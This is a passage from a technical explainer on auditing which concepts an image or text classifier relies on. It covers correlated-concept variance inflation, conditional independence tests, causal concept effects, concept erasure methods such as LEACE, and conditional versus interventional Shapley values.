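σ² / Σ eᵢ² ≈ σ² / (n × (1 − r²))

If the concepts were uncorrelated, the variance of the estimate would be σ²/n. A correlation of r between two concepts multiplies that variance by 1/(1 − r²), called the variance inflation factor. With more than two concepts, r² becomes the share of the concept's variance that all the others together predict.

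Suppose the unexplained part of the classifier's logit has a variance of 4 and the auditor has 400 images. The true coefficient of the pen mark is still 1.

| Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.17 | 0.67 to 1.33 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.32 | 0.37 to 1.63 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.71 | −0.39 to 2.39 |

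An auditor can also use the factor to calculate how many more images would make up for the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, it takes about 4,100 images to reach the precision that 400 would give if the concepts were uncorrelated. At 0.99, the 400 images aren't enough to determine even whether ink raises or lowers the logit.

The sum of the two coefficients is much easier to estimate than either one alone, because when one estimate is too high the other is usually too low. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the sum is 0.10, one seventh of the standard error of either coefficient. The auditor knows quite precisely the effect of increasing both ruler and ink by one standard deviation, but not how much each contributes.

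This inflation doesn't affect marginal scores. At a correlation of 0.8, the slope of the logit on the ruler alone has a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the ruler's coefficient in the joint regression. But the slope estimates 2.8, while the ruler's coefficient is 2.

Allocation rules show a similar pattern. Grömping places LMG closer to the marginal view of importance and PMVD closer to the conditional one. This fits her simulations, in which PMVD's shares varied more across samples than LMG's when correlations were positive. She drew 500 samples for each of many combinations of coefficients, correlations, sample sizes and values of R². PMVD's disadvantage was largest when the coefficients were similar. When correlations were moderately negative, PMVD usually varied slightly less than LMG, but this advantage was typically much smaller than LMG's advantage in other cases. PMVD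 often shows larger gaps between important and unimportant predictors, but in the applications she had seen, this did not lead to more statistically significant differences because the shares were also less certain.

### Intervals for shares

An auditor who reports a share of 57% should also report how much that figure might change with another sample of the same kind. The usual way to estimate this is the bootstrap. The auditor draws 400 images at random with replacement from an audit dataset of 400, so some images appear several times and others not at all, and then recomputes the shares. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each share form an interval for that share.

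Fryer and colleagues instead derive a confidence interval for LMG shares analytically. An LMG share is a formula in the correlations among the concepts and the logit, and statisticians know how estimated correlations scatter around the true ones in large samples. Combining this scatter with the formula's slope with respect to each correlation gives the standard error of the share, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated share. The method needs no resampling, but it assumes that the joint distribution has a certain shape, which yes-or-no labels may not have. Dropping that assumption requires estimating many more quantities, 31,465 for 30 concepts.

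In simulations with three predictors, the two kinds of interval usually performed about equally well. When all the correlations were at least 0.3 and the sample was larger than 100, the analytic 95% intervals contained the true share at least 90% of the time. Grömping found that in some situations, bootstrap intervals for LMG missed the true share up to about twice as often as intended.

When no predictor was related to the outcome, every true share was 0, and none of the bootstrap intervals contained 0. Even pure noise raises R² a little, so practically every resample gives a concept a positive share, and the interval lies entirely above 0. Analytic intervals can extend below 0, and nearly all of them contained the true value. A bootstrap interval that excludes 0 is therefore not evidence that a concept matters.

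Neither kind of interval accounts for the choice of dataset. With a million images, the intervals for the ruler would both be very narrow, around 56.6% for the second clinic and 87.5% for the third.

### Three hypotheses about a concept

An auditor can also leave the size of a concept's importance aside and test only whether it matters. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the concept does not matter, and rejects it if the data would be too surprising under it. Teneggi and Sulam define three null hypotheses, of which the first two deny the global and conditional importance described earlier:

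1. Marginal: the network's output is statistically independent of the concept.
2. Conditional: the output is independent of the concept once the values of all the other listed concepts are known.
3. Conditional for one input: for a given image, take the observed values of some of the other concepts. Adding the observed value of this concept does not change the distribution of outputs among representations with those values.

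The three clinics show why the first two can lead to different conclusions. If the concepts follow a joint normal distribution, the marginal hypothesis about the pen mark is false in the first two clinics but true in the third, where the correlation of −0.5 exactly cancels the pen mark's effect. The conditional hypothesis is false in all three because the pen mark's coefficient is always 1. With a complete list of concepts and enough images, a conditional test would therefore give the same answer in every clinic, whereas LMG shares vary among them.

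Teneggi and Sulam measure the amount of a concept in an image by the position of the image's representation along the concept's direction. They prove that when the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, it can still depend statistically on the amount of a concept whose direction is perpendicular to the weights. In layer A, for example, where the two numbers are ruler and pen mark, a network that ignores the pen mark has the weights (2, 0). These are perpendicular to the pen-mark direction (0, 1), but if ruler and pen mark have a correlation of 0.8, the pen mark still predicts the logit.

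### Testing by betting

To test these hypotheses, Teneggi and Sulam imagine a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a wealth of 1. At each step the gambler stakes a fraction of the current wealth and receives a payoff between −1 and 1:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + fraction staked × payoff)

The payoff must average 0 if the null hypothesis is true, so nobody can expect to gain by betting against it. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

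Each step of the marginal test takes two new images, pairs each image's output with its concept value, and compares these pairs with the ones made by swapping the two concept values. If the output is independent of the concept, the swap makes no systematic difference. Otherwise the gambler can learn from earlier images how real pairs differ from swapped ones, and win by betting on that difference.

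The conditional test replaces the concept's value with a random one that fits the image's other concepts. This requires a good model of how the concepts depend on each other. The test for one input generates some representations that match the image on a set of concepts and others that match it on the same set plus the concept being tested, then compares the resulting outputs.

The gambler's wealth grows faster when the dependence is stronger. If it grows by 10% per step, the test rejects after 32 steps, and if it grows by 1%, after 302. Teneggi and Sulam rank the concepts by this number of steps, though they have no guarantee yet about how well it reflects the strength of the dependence. When testing many concepts, they also raise the threshold to limit the expected proportion of false discoveries. With 20 concepts, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200, and so on.

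The tests were checked on a network that counted coloured digits in artificial images with over 99% accuracy. The number of red threes in an image depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, and the number of green fives depended on the number of blue zeros. As expected, the marginal test linked the predicted number of red threes to blue zeros, but the conditional test, which accounts for the other digits, did not. With only 100 images, however, the conditional test had too little data and ranked irrelevant blue twos above green fives. A version with a simpler measure of dependence almost never rejected the null hypothesis.

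In the test for single images, which did not include red threes in its list of concepts, green fives were important whenever the image contained an orange three. The test detected a dependence that came from how the researchers had composed the images. A network that counts red threes correctly would give the same answer if someone added a green five to the picture. A heat map of the relevant pixels highlighted only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam consider this a weakness of heat maps, but it is the correct result if the question is what the network relies on.

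On photographs of animals, Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 concepts for each of ten species, half of them common in that species and half absent. Conditional tests rejected the null hypothesis less often than marginal ones and took longer. When the ten top-ranked concepts were compared with the common ones, the F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.65 for marginal tests, 0.57 for conditional tests and 0.53 for a linear concept model. On individual bird photographs, the score was 0.93 when the test accounted for one or two other concepts and 0.88 when it accounted for four. They expected this drop because each further concept leaves less for the tested one to add. As in the bird experiment of Bai and colleagues, a high score doesn't show that the network uses the attributes.

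### The generalised covariance measure

A simpler conditional test needs only two regressions and no random substitutes. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proposed it for any three sets of variables. To test the pen mark, an auditor would

1. predict the pen mark from the other concepts and keep the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values;
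2. predict the logit from the other concepts, again without the pen mark, and keep those residuals;
3. multiply the two residuals for each image;
4. compute T = √n × (average of the products) / (standard deviation of the products).

If the pen mark adds nothing, the products average about 0 and T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

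In the skin example, the pen mark's residuals have a variance of 1 − r², and the logit's residuals contain them multiplied by the pen mark's coefficient. The products therefore average

coefficient × (1 − r²)

which is 0.36 at a correlation of 0.8, and 0 if the network ignores the pen mark.

The regressions don't have to be linear. An auditor can use any method that predicts well, and greater accuracy in one of the two predictions can partly make up for error in the other. The product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, which holds if each shrinks faster than 1/√n.

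Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Shah and Peters prove that if the other concepts take continuous values, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate within a set limit in every case of conditional independence can't detect any dependence at a rate above that limit. The proof uses the fact that one variable can be encoded in another. Suppose someone wrote each image's pen-mark value into the distant decimal places of its ruler value. The exact ruler value would then determine the pen-mark value, so the pen mark would add no further information. But the data would look almost the same as before, so no test could tell the two situations apart.

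The theorem doesn't apply if all the other concepts are yes-or-no labels, because the auditor can then compare images with and without ink within each combination of those labels. But 29 other labels have about 537 million combinations, and nearly all of them would contain no images, so in practice the auditor has to rely on a regression again.

The measure can also miss a dependence that averages out. In the earlier example of a ruler with opposite effects on pale and dark skin, the products cancel and T stays near 0. Shah and Peters test several variables at once by comparing the largest of their T values with a stricter threshold. An auditor could add a variable such as ruler × skin tone so that the test could detect the effect.

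### What a rejection proves

If a conditional test's conditions hold, a rejection is evidence that the concept's association with the logit doesn't come only from its correlation with the other listed concepts. A TCAV score or a marginal test can't establish this. But a rejection doesn't show that the network relies on the concept, because an unlisted concept may explain the association, as with the red threes.

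Errors in the labels can have the same effect. Suppose the network uses only the ruler, with logit = 2 × ruler, and the correlation between ruler and ink is 0.8. If the recorded ruler values have random errors with variance 0.25, a regression on the recorded values gives ink a coefficient of 0.66, because ink helps predict the part of the true ruler value that the labels miss. With enough images, a conditional test would almost always reject independence between ink and the logit, even though the network ignores ink.

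A failure to reject proves even less when concepts are near-copies. In the example with 400 images and an unexplained variance of 4, the generalised covariance measure detects the pen mark's coefficient of 1 almost every time at a correlation of 0.8, about 86% of the time at 0.95, and only about 29% of the time at 0.99, because the pen mark's residuals then have almost no variance left. The betting test also struggles at a correlation of 0.99, because the random substitute typically differs from the real value by only 0.2 standard deviations, which leaves the gambler little difference to bet on. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, warn that conditional measures can substantially deflate the importance of correlated predictors.

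If two concepts are exact copies, each perfectly predicts the other. Both conditional null hypotheses are then true, meaning that each concept is independent of the network's output given the other, even if the network depends on nothing else. *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance* (Reyero Lobo, 2025) proposes a minimal requirement that a variable's importance be zero exactly when it is conditionally independent of the outcome. This extends exclusion and inclusion beyond linear models. But the paper's framework requires that no variable be a function of the others, which rules out exact copies.

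As with R², treating near-copies as a group avoids the problem. Suppose "ruler" and "tick marks" have a correlation of 0.99 and the network uses them equally, with a coefficient of 1 each. If the auditor tests "ruler" while accounting for "tick marks", T is typically about 1.4. If the auditor tests both labels together, accounting only for the remaining concepts, each has a T of about 11.5. The auditor can then reject the hypothesis that neither label matters.

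## Changing one concept and watching the output

The network is a program, so an auditor can run it on images that the dataset doesn't contain. A statistician studying house prices has no equivalent test. In the invented skin-classifier example, an image with a ruler value of 1.5 and a pen-mark value of 0.5 has a logit of 3.5. If the auditor raises the ruler value to 2.5 and leaves the pen-mark value unchanged, the logit rises to 5.5. The difference of 2 is the ruler's coefficient, and the correlation between rulers and pen marks doesn't affect it.

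Changing one concept at a time also works for concepts that almost always appear together, such as "ruler" and "tick marks". Regression scores barely showed whether a network uses both or only the ruler, but we can find out by removing the tick marks from a picture and checking whether the output changes. The method fails only if nobody can change one concept without the other, for instance because both labels mean the same thing.

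Changing one concept and watching the output shows whether and how strongly a network relies on that concept, but not how to divide the logit's variance across real images between correlated concepts. Even though the coefficients of 2 and 1 were known from the start, the cross term of 3.2 units still belonged to neither concept.

### Edited and generated images

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept as

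average output when the concept is set to present − average output when it is set to absent

The causal concept effect measures how the average output changes when the ruler concept is set directly. The average output for images that happen to contain a ruler also includes the effect of the ink that tends to come with it. Per standard deviation of ruler, the difference in observed averages is 2.8, while the causal concept effect is 2.

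One experiment tested this method on generated pictures of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. The researchers varied how strongly colour went with direction in the training images. Since they could redraw any bar in the other colour, they knew the true effect of colour on the network's output. They also trained a generative model to produce pairs of pictures that differed only in colour, as an auditor would have to do with photographs.

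| Share of red bars (horizontal, vertical) | True effect of colour | Difference in observed averages | TCAV score | Effect in newly generated pairs | Effect in edited test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 98%, 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

We can learn almost nothing about the network from the difference in observed averages. In the first row, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would show a difference of 0.20, because 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal. A TCAV score is the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity, which is a different scale, so 1.00 is not an overestimate of 0.58. But a score of 0.76 for a colour that the network ignores is misleading on any scale.

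The strength of the correlation between colour and orientation isn't enough to tell whether the network uses colour either. In another dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and the network still ignored colour. When the proportions were 98% and 2%, it relied heavily on colour.

The last column shows that edited images can understate a concept's effect. When the generative model altered existing test images instead of producing new pairs, the measured effect was about half the true effect in two rows and a tenth of it in another. Edits also understated the effect with photographs of bathrooms and showers into which the researchers had pasted an object. In the most biased dataset, the true effect was 0.69 and the edits gave 0.35. A small measured effect can therefore mean that the edit was weak.

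Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for an editing method. Changing the class, such as turning a 3 into a 7, should change the output a lot, and changing a meaningless random label should not change it. They point out that a method can pass both and still give wrong answers for the concept of interest.

### Restaurant reviews

People can edit text by hand to change one concept. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed. Each of the four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise) could be positive, negative or not mentioned. This produced 15,089 texts. Five other people then labelled the aspects of each text, and a majority confirmed the intended change in 99% of the edits. Five people also gave each text an overall rating of one to five stars.

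The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the star rating. The table shows by how many stars a rating rose when an aspect changed from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT captured the real effects. It did capture their order, but it reacted to service about 45% more strongly than people did.

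The edited pairs can also test explanation methods, which have to predict how much BERT's output changes without using the edited text. A very simple method did best overall. It finds another real review with the aspects the edited one would have, and compares BERT's outputs for that review and the original. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did worse. Only two other methods matched the simple one on any of the three error measures. One of them predicts BERT's output from all four aspects with a logistic regression, so it is related to the conditional scores. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the simple method and the regression used information about which change to predict and estimates of all the aspects, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP had neither.

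### Total and direct effects

The crowdworkers kept the other aspects fixed, but changing one concept in the world can change another. In the earlier scanner example, the setting affects the brightness of X-ray images. Suppose that the network now responds to both:

brightness = 0.8 × setting + other influences

logit = 2 × brightness + 1 × setting

All the variables are standardised. If the auditor raises the setting by 1 and holds the brightness fixed, the logit rises by 1, which is the direct effect. If the auditor instead lets the brightness change with the setting, the brightness rises by 0.8, which adds another 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the logit. The total effect is 2.6.

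Ruler and pen mark have the same coefficients and the same correlation of 0.8, but the pen mark's total effect is only 1 because neither concept causes the other. As with Grömping's two causal models, the auditor can't distinguish the two cases using only labels and logits, and has to know how the images were produced.

The right effect, like the right share of credit, depends on the question. An auditor needs the total effect for questions about the hospital's scanner settings and the direct effect for questions about the network's own response to the setting.

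In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a successor to the restaurant benchmark that focuses on total effects. They wrote equations for how concepts influence one another in three settings: CVs, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about violence at work. To create a text, they drew concept values from the equations and had the language model GPT-4o write it from these values, a template and an invented author. To change a concept, they set it to a new value, recomputed every concept that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again, with all the random influences unchanged.

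Earlier work on the restaurant reviews found that a language model that rewrites the text gave the best explanations. On the new data, this method ordered pairs of effects correctly only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best method, which was right 74% of the time, looks for a real text that has the changed concept and is similar to the original in the representation of a network trained on the same task. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short texts, and that this helped them when human edits were the standard.

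Even the best method got the order right only 70% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 88% for a small fine-tuned network. The method's own network is similar to the small one, which probably gave it an advantage there.

The benchmark also measures how strongly the models respond to a change in a concept. When the researchers changed the gender in a CV, GPT-4o's class probabilities moved by 0.21 in total, compared with a true effect of 0.37 in the equations. For age, the figures were 0.36 and 0.91. Toker and colleagues attribute this low sensitivity to training that discourages models from using demographic information.

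The evidence for that explanation is mixed. In the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any other model tested, and more strongly than the equations justified (0.72 against 0.48). The CV figures are also total effects. In those equations, gender influences the applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience, so changing the gender on a CV can also change the education, and a model that did not use gender could still rate the CV differently.

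A direct effect is better evidence for a claim about discrimination. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines concept effects for language models this way, by changing one concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and keeping everything else the same, including their genders. It then compares the effects with how often the model mentions each concept when it explains its answer. The explanations are not faithful if they rarely mention age even though changing it changes the answer.

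### Erasing a concept from a representation

It is hard to edit a patient's sex in an X-ray or the grammar of a sentence. Many researchers therefore remove the concept from a layer's representation instead, and run the rest of the network on the result.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested how removing a property, such as a word's part of speech, affects BERT's predictions. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from BERT's last layer, removed the directions the classifier used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it did 94% of the time before any removal. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

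| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
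| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows support the distinction between information that can be decoded from the network and information that the network uses. A probe can find the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would (59%), but removing this information does no harm.

The first row is much weaker evidence than it looks. The layer has only 768 numbers, so removing any 738 directions leaves almost nothing. When the researchers repeated the test with the word hidden from BERT, as it is in training, the procedure removed everything, and the random control did equally badly. By their own criterion, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles at this layer.

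The procedure has to remove so many directions partly because the concepts are correlated. Layer A of the skin classifier, for example, holds two numbers, the ruler value and the pen-mark value, which have a correlation of 0.8. The first classifier for ink uses the pen-mark value, so the procedure removes it. But the ruler value still predicts 64% of the variance in ink, so the next classifier uses that, and the procedure removes it too, leaving nothing in the layer.

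### Why erasure also removes correlated concepts

*LEACE* (2023) presents a gentler method. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at predicting a concept exactly when every number in the layer has zero covariance with the concept. It then gives a formula for the smallest edit that achieves this. In layer A, the formula for erasing the pen mark turns the two numbers into

first number: ruler − 0.8 × pen mark

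second number: 0

The ruler value has lost the part that ink predicts. It has to, because otherwise someone could still use it to predict the ink.

Suppose the network ignores the pen mark, with logit = 2 × ruler. Erasing the pen mark changes the logit to 2 × ruler − 1.6 × pen mark. The average squared change is 1.6² = 2.56, or 64% of the original variance of 4, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the network relies on the pen mark. For the original classifier, the logit changes by 2.6 × pen mark, and the average squared change is 82.4% of the variance. Both percentages are the pen mark's marginal importance. Whenever the logit is a weighted sum and a linear probe can read the concept perfectly, erasing the concept this way measures the same thing as regressing the logit on that concept alone.

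Elazar and colleagues knew that erasing a property could also remove correlated ones, so they included a check. They gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input, retrained the last step, and found that accuracy recovered for most properties. But this check would not detect the problem in layer A. Given the pen mark value again, the retrained step can compute 2 × (ruler − 0.8 × pen mark) + 1.6 × pen mark = 2 × ruler, which restores every logit of a network that never used the pen mark.

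*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing one concept from a network can also remove information about a correlated one. The study used 19,237 chest X-rays. Doctors treat pneumothorax, air around the lung, with a chest tube, and 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. When the researchers used LEACE to erase the chest-tube concept from a network's representations, the AUC of a linear probe for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

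The detailed results match the formula for layer A, in which ink counts against melanoma after the erasure. Before the erasure, the probe distinguished patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube more easily from patients with both (0.949) than from patients with only a pneumothorax (0.886). Afterwards, it did much worse on the pneumothorax patients with tubes (0.614) than on those without (0.808).

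He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If a task and a concept are correlated, any edit that makes the concept linearly unreadable both in the whole dataset and among images with the same diagnosis also destroys the linear signal for the task. They therefore propose removing only the differences between images with the same diagnosis. This left the probe with an AUC of 0.865. This method's advantage depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity portraits, most of them weakly correlated, the advantage was small on average and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

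Their purpose was to hide patients' treatment history when hospitals share data, but the idea also applies to audits. In layer A, the equivalent edit keeps the ruler value and replaces the pen-mark value with the one the ruler predicts, 0.8 × ruler. If the network ignores the pen mark, the logit doesn't change. In the original classifier, the change has a variance of 0.36. This is the pen mark's conditional importance, 4.4% of 8.2. An auditor who erases a concept therefore faces the same choice as one who runs regressions.

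*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents another method, which makes the concept unreadable in the dataset as a whole while keeping the information that matters for the task. A proof by He and colleagues shows that such a method must leave the concept partly readable among images with the same diagnosis. In their X-ray tests, linear probes retrained after this method was applied scored within 0.009 of those retrained after LEACE.

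Overlapping concept directions cause a separate problem, even when the concepts are uncorrelated in the data. If two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, projecting one out leaves only 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, which is 36% for ρ = 0.8. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a linear edit can preserve the other direction completely, but must then stretch some representations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.7 for a similarity of 0.8 and 7.1 for 0.99, and no such edit exists when the directions are identical.

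A finding of no effect can also mislead. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure, so the later layers of a network, which are nonlinear, may still use it. The same limits apply to steering, which changes a generative model's behaviour by shifting its representations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a model to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE.

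Erasing a concept can still show that an explanation has little to do with the output. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, found that switching off concepts discovered by earlier methods often hardly changed a language model's predictions. For BERT on film reviews, they measured how accurately the concepts reproduced the model's predictions. Switching off a ConceptSHAP concept changed this accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points, compared with 9.47 points for a concept from their own method, though they had trained that method to find concepts with a large effect.

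### Balancing the data

If editing is impossible, the auditor can choose or weight the images so that the concepts are no longer correlated. Suppose an audit dataset has 160 images with both ruler and ink, 160 with neither, 40 with only a ruler and 40 with only ink, so the two labels have a correlation of 0.6. Weighting each image in the two large groups by 0.625 and each image in the two small groups by 2.5 gives every group a total weight of 100 and reduces the correlation to 0. The difference in weighted average logit between images with and without a ruler is then the ruler's own effect, as long as no unlisted concept interferes.

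Verdinelli and Wasserman outline a general version for any kind of variable, with the weight

weight = (frequency of the combination if the concepts were independent) / (its actual frequency)

Weighting the images makes the estimate less precise. In the example, 80 of the 400 images carry half the weight, so the dataset gives about the same precision as 256 equally weighted images. If the correlation is 1, no set of weights can separate the concepts.

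Researchers can also retrain the network on balanced data, as Rane and colleagues do, but this produces a different network. If the new network classifies moles as well as the old one, the task doesn't require rulers, though the old network may still have used them.

### Unnatural inputs and imprecise edits

A common objection to interventions is that they test the network on inputs that can't occur. Owen and Prieur discuss such "holes" in the data, where some combinations of values are impossible. For example, tick marks need a ruler to be printed on. A network could behave normally on every real photograph but raise its melanoma score sharply when tick marks appear without a ruler. Deleting the ruler and leaving the marks would then produce a large effect, although no patient's result ever depends on it.

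How much this objection matters depends on the claim. For the imagined network, it is true that the output would change if this concept changed alone, but false that the concept affects results in the clinic. An auditor who wants to make the second claim should only use edits that could occur there. The objection matters little for rulers and ink, because a photograph with a ruler and no ink is ordinary.

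The objection applies more strongly to edits of representations, since nobody can tell whether 1,024 numbers are plausible by looking at them. In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) assume that representations of natural inputs lie close to a structured surface with fewer dimensions than the layer. They estimate this surface from real examples and allow only edits that stay on it. Across 119 text and image settings, the best version of their method achieved state-of-the-art nonlinear erasure, which they take as support for the assumption.

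Staying close to natural inputs can conflict with changing only one concept. If tick marks never occur without a ruler, the only natural way to remove the ruler is to remove the tick marks too. The experiment then measures the combined effect of removing both.

An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. A generative model that learned from photographs in which rulers and ink go together may add some ink whenever it adds a ruler. If one edit adds 1 unit of ruler and 0.3 units of ink, the logit rises by 2.3, and the ruler seems more important than it is. The auditor can correct for this by measuring the side effects. Suppose a second edit, meant to add ink, adds 1 unit of ink and 0.2 units of ruler, and raises the logit by 1.4. Then

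ruler effect + 0.3 × ink effect = 2.3

0.2 × ruler effect + ink effect = 1.4

and the solution is 2 and 1. This works only if the logit is a weighted sum and the auditor has labelled everything that the edits change. It doesn't require perfect edits, only edits that mix the concepts in different proportions.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

The choice between observed and altered combinations also appears in Shapley values, which many auditors use to explain single predictions. Computing them requires the expected logit when only some concepts are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. For conditional Shapley values, the missing concepts are drawn from images that match the known values, which keeps the correlations. For interventional Shapley values, also called marginal, they are drawn from all images regardless of the known values, which breaks the correlations. People often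 call the first "true to the data" and the second "true to the model".

Take the image with a ruler value of 1.5, a pen-mark value of 0.5 and a logit of 3.5. Knowing only the ruler, the conditional kind expects 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units of ink, and hence a logit of 3 + 1.2 = 4.2. Knowing only the ink, it expects 0.4 units of ruler and a logit of 1.3. The Shapley values are therefore

ruler = (4.2 + (3.5 − 1.3)) / 2 = 3.2

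pen mark = (1.3 + (3.5 − 4.2)) / 2 = 0.3

The interventional kind always fills in the average, 0, so the expected logit is 3 from the ruler alone and 0.5 from the ink alone. These are also the Shapley values. If the network ignores ink, the logit is 3. The interventional kind then gives ink a credit of 0, but the conditional kind gives it 0.4, for the same reason that LMG credits ignored concepts.

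Reyero Lobo compares conditional and interventional credit, measured by how much each variable improves predictions on average over a dataset. Only the interventional kind gives zero to every variable that adds nothing once the others are known. In a simulation, the conditional kind credited a variable that did not appear in the formula for the outcome. Owen and Prieur prefer the conditional kind, partly because it never uses impossible combinations of inputs.

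The interventional kind is better for claims about what a network relies on, provided that the network behaves sensibly on the combinations of concepts this kind requires. The conditional kind measures how much learning that an image contains ink should change one's expectation of the logit. That can be useful to someone who sees the concepts but can't run the network, but it is misleading when auditors present the result as the network's reasons.

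### Decorrelated importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated importance, the loss from dropping a concept if the concepts were independent, applies the same idea to variance. To picture that independence, imagine taking the ruler value from one image and the pen-mark value from another, chosen at random. The importance of the ruler is the part of the logit's variance that remains, on average, when the ink is held fixed:

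importance of ruler = average of (logit − average logit for that amount of ink)²

In the linear example, these values are 4 and 1 units at any correlation. When the model includes interactions and the concepts are independent, the measure equals the total Sobol index multiplied by the output variance.

This quantity is hard to estimate in ordinary regression because the statistician has to predict the outcome for combinations of values that rarely or never occur in the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated four cases with 10,000 observations each and fitted the regression in three ways. The confidence intervals contained the true value between 0% and 88% of the time, depending on the case and the method. Simpler models that assume a particular form for the variable's effect often did better, but no version worked in every case.

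Auditors are in a better position because they don't have to guess how the network would respond to a lot of ink and no ruler. They can show it such an image and read off the logit. To do this, they need a way to make the image and some assurance that the edit changed only the ruler.
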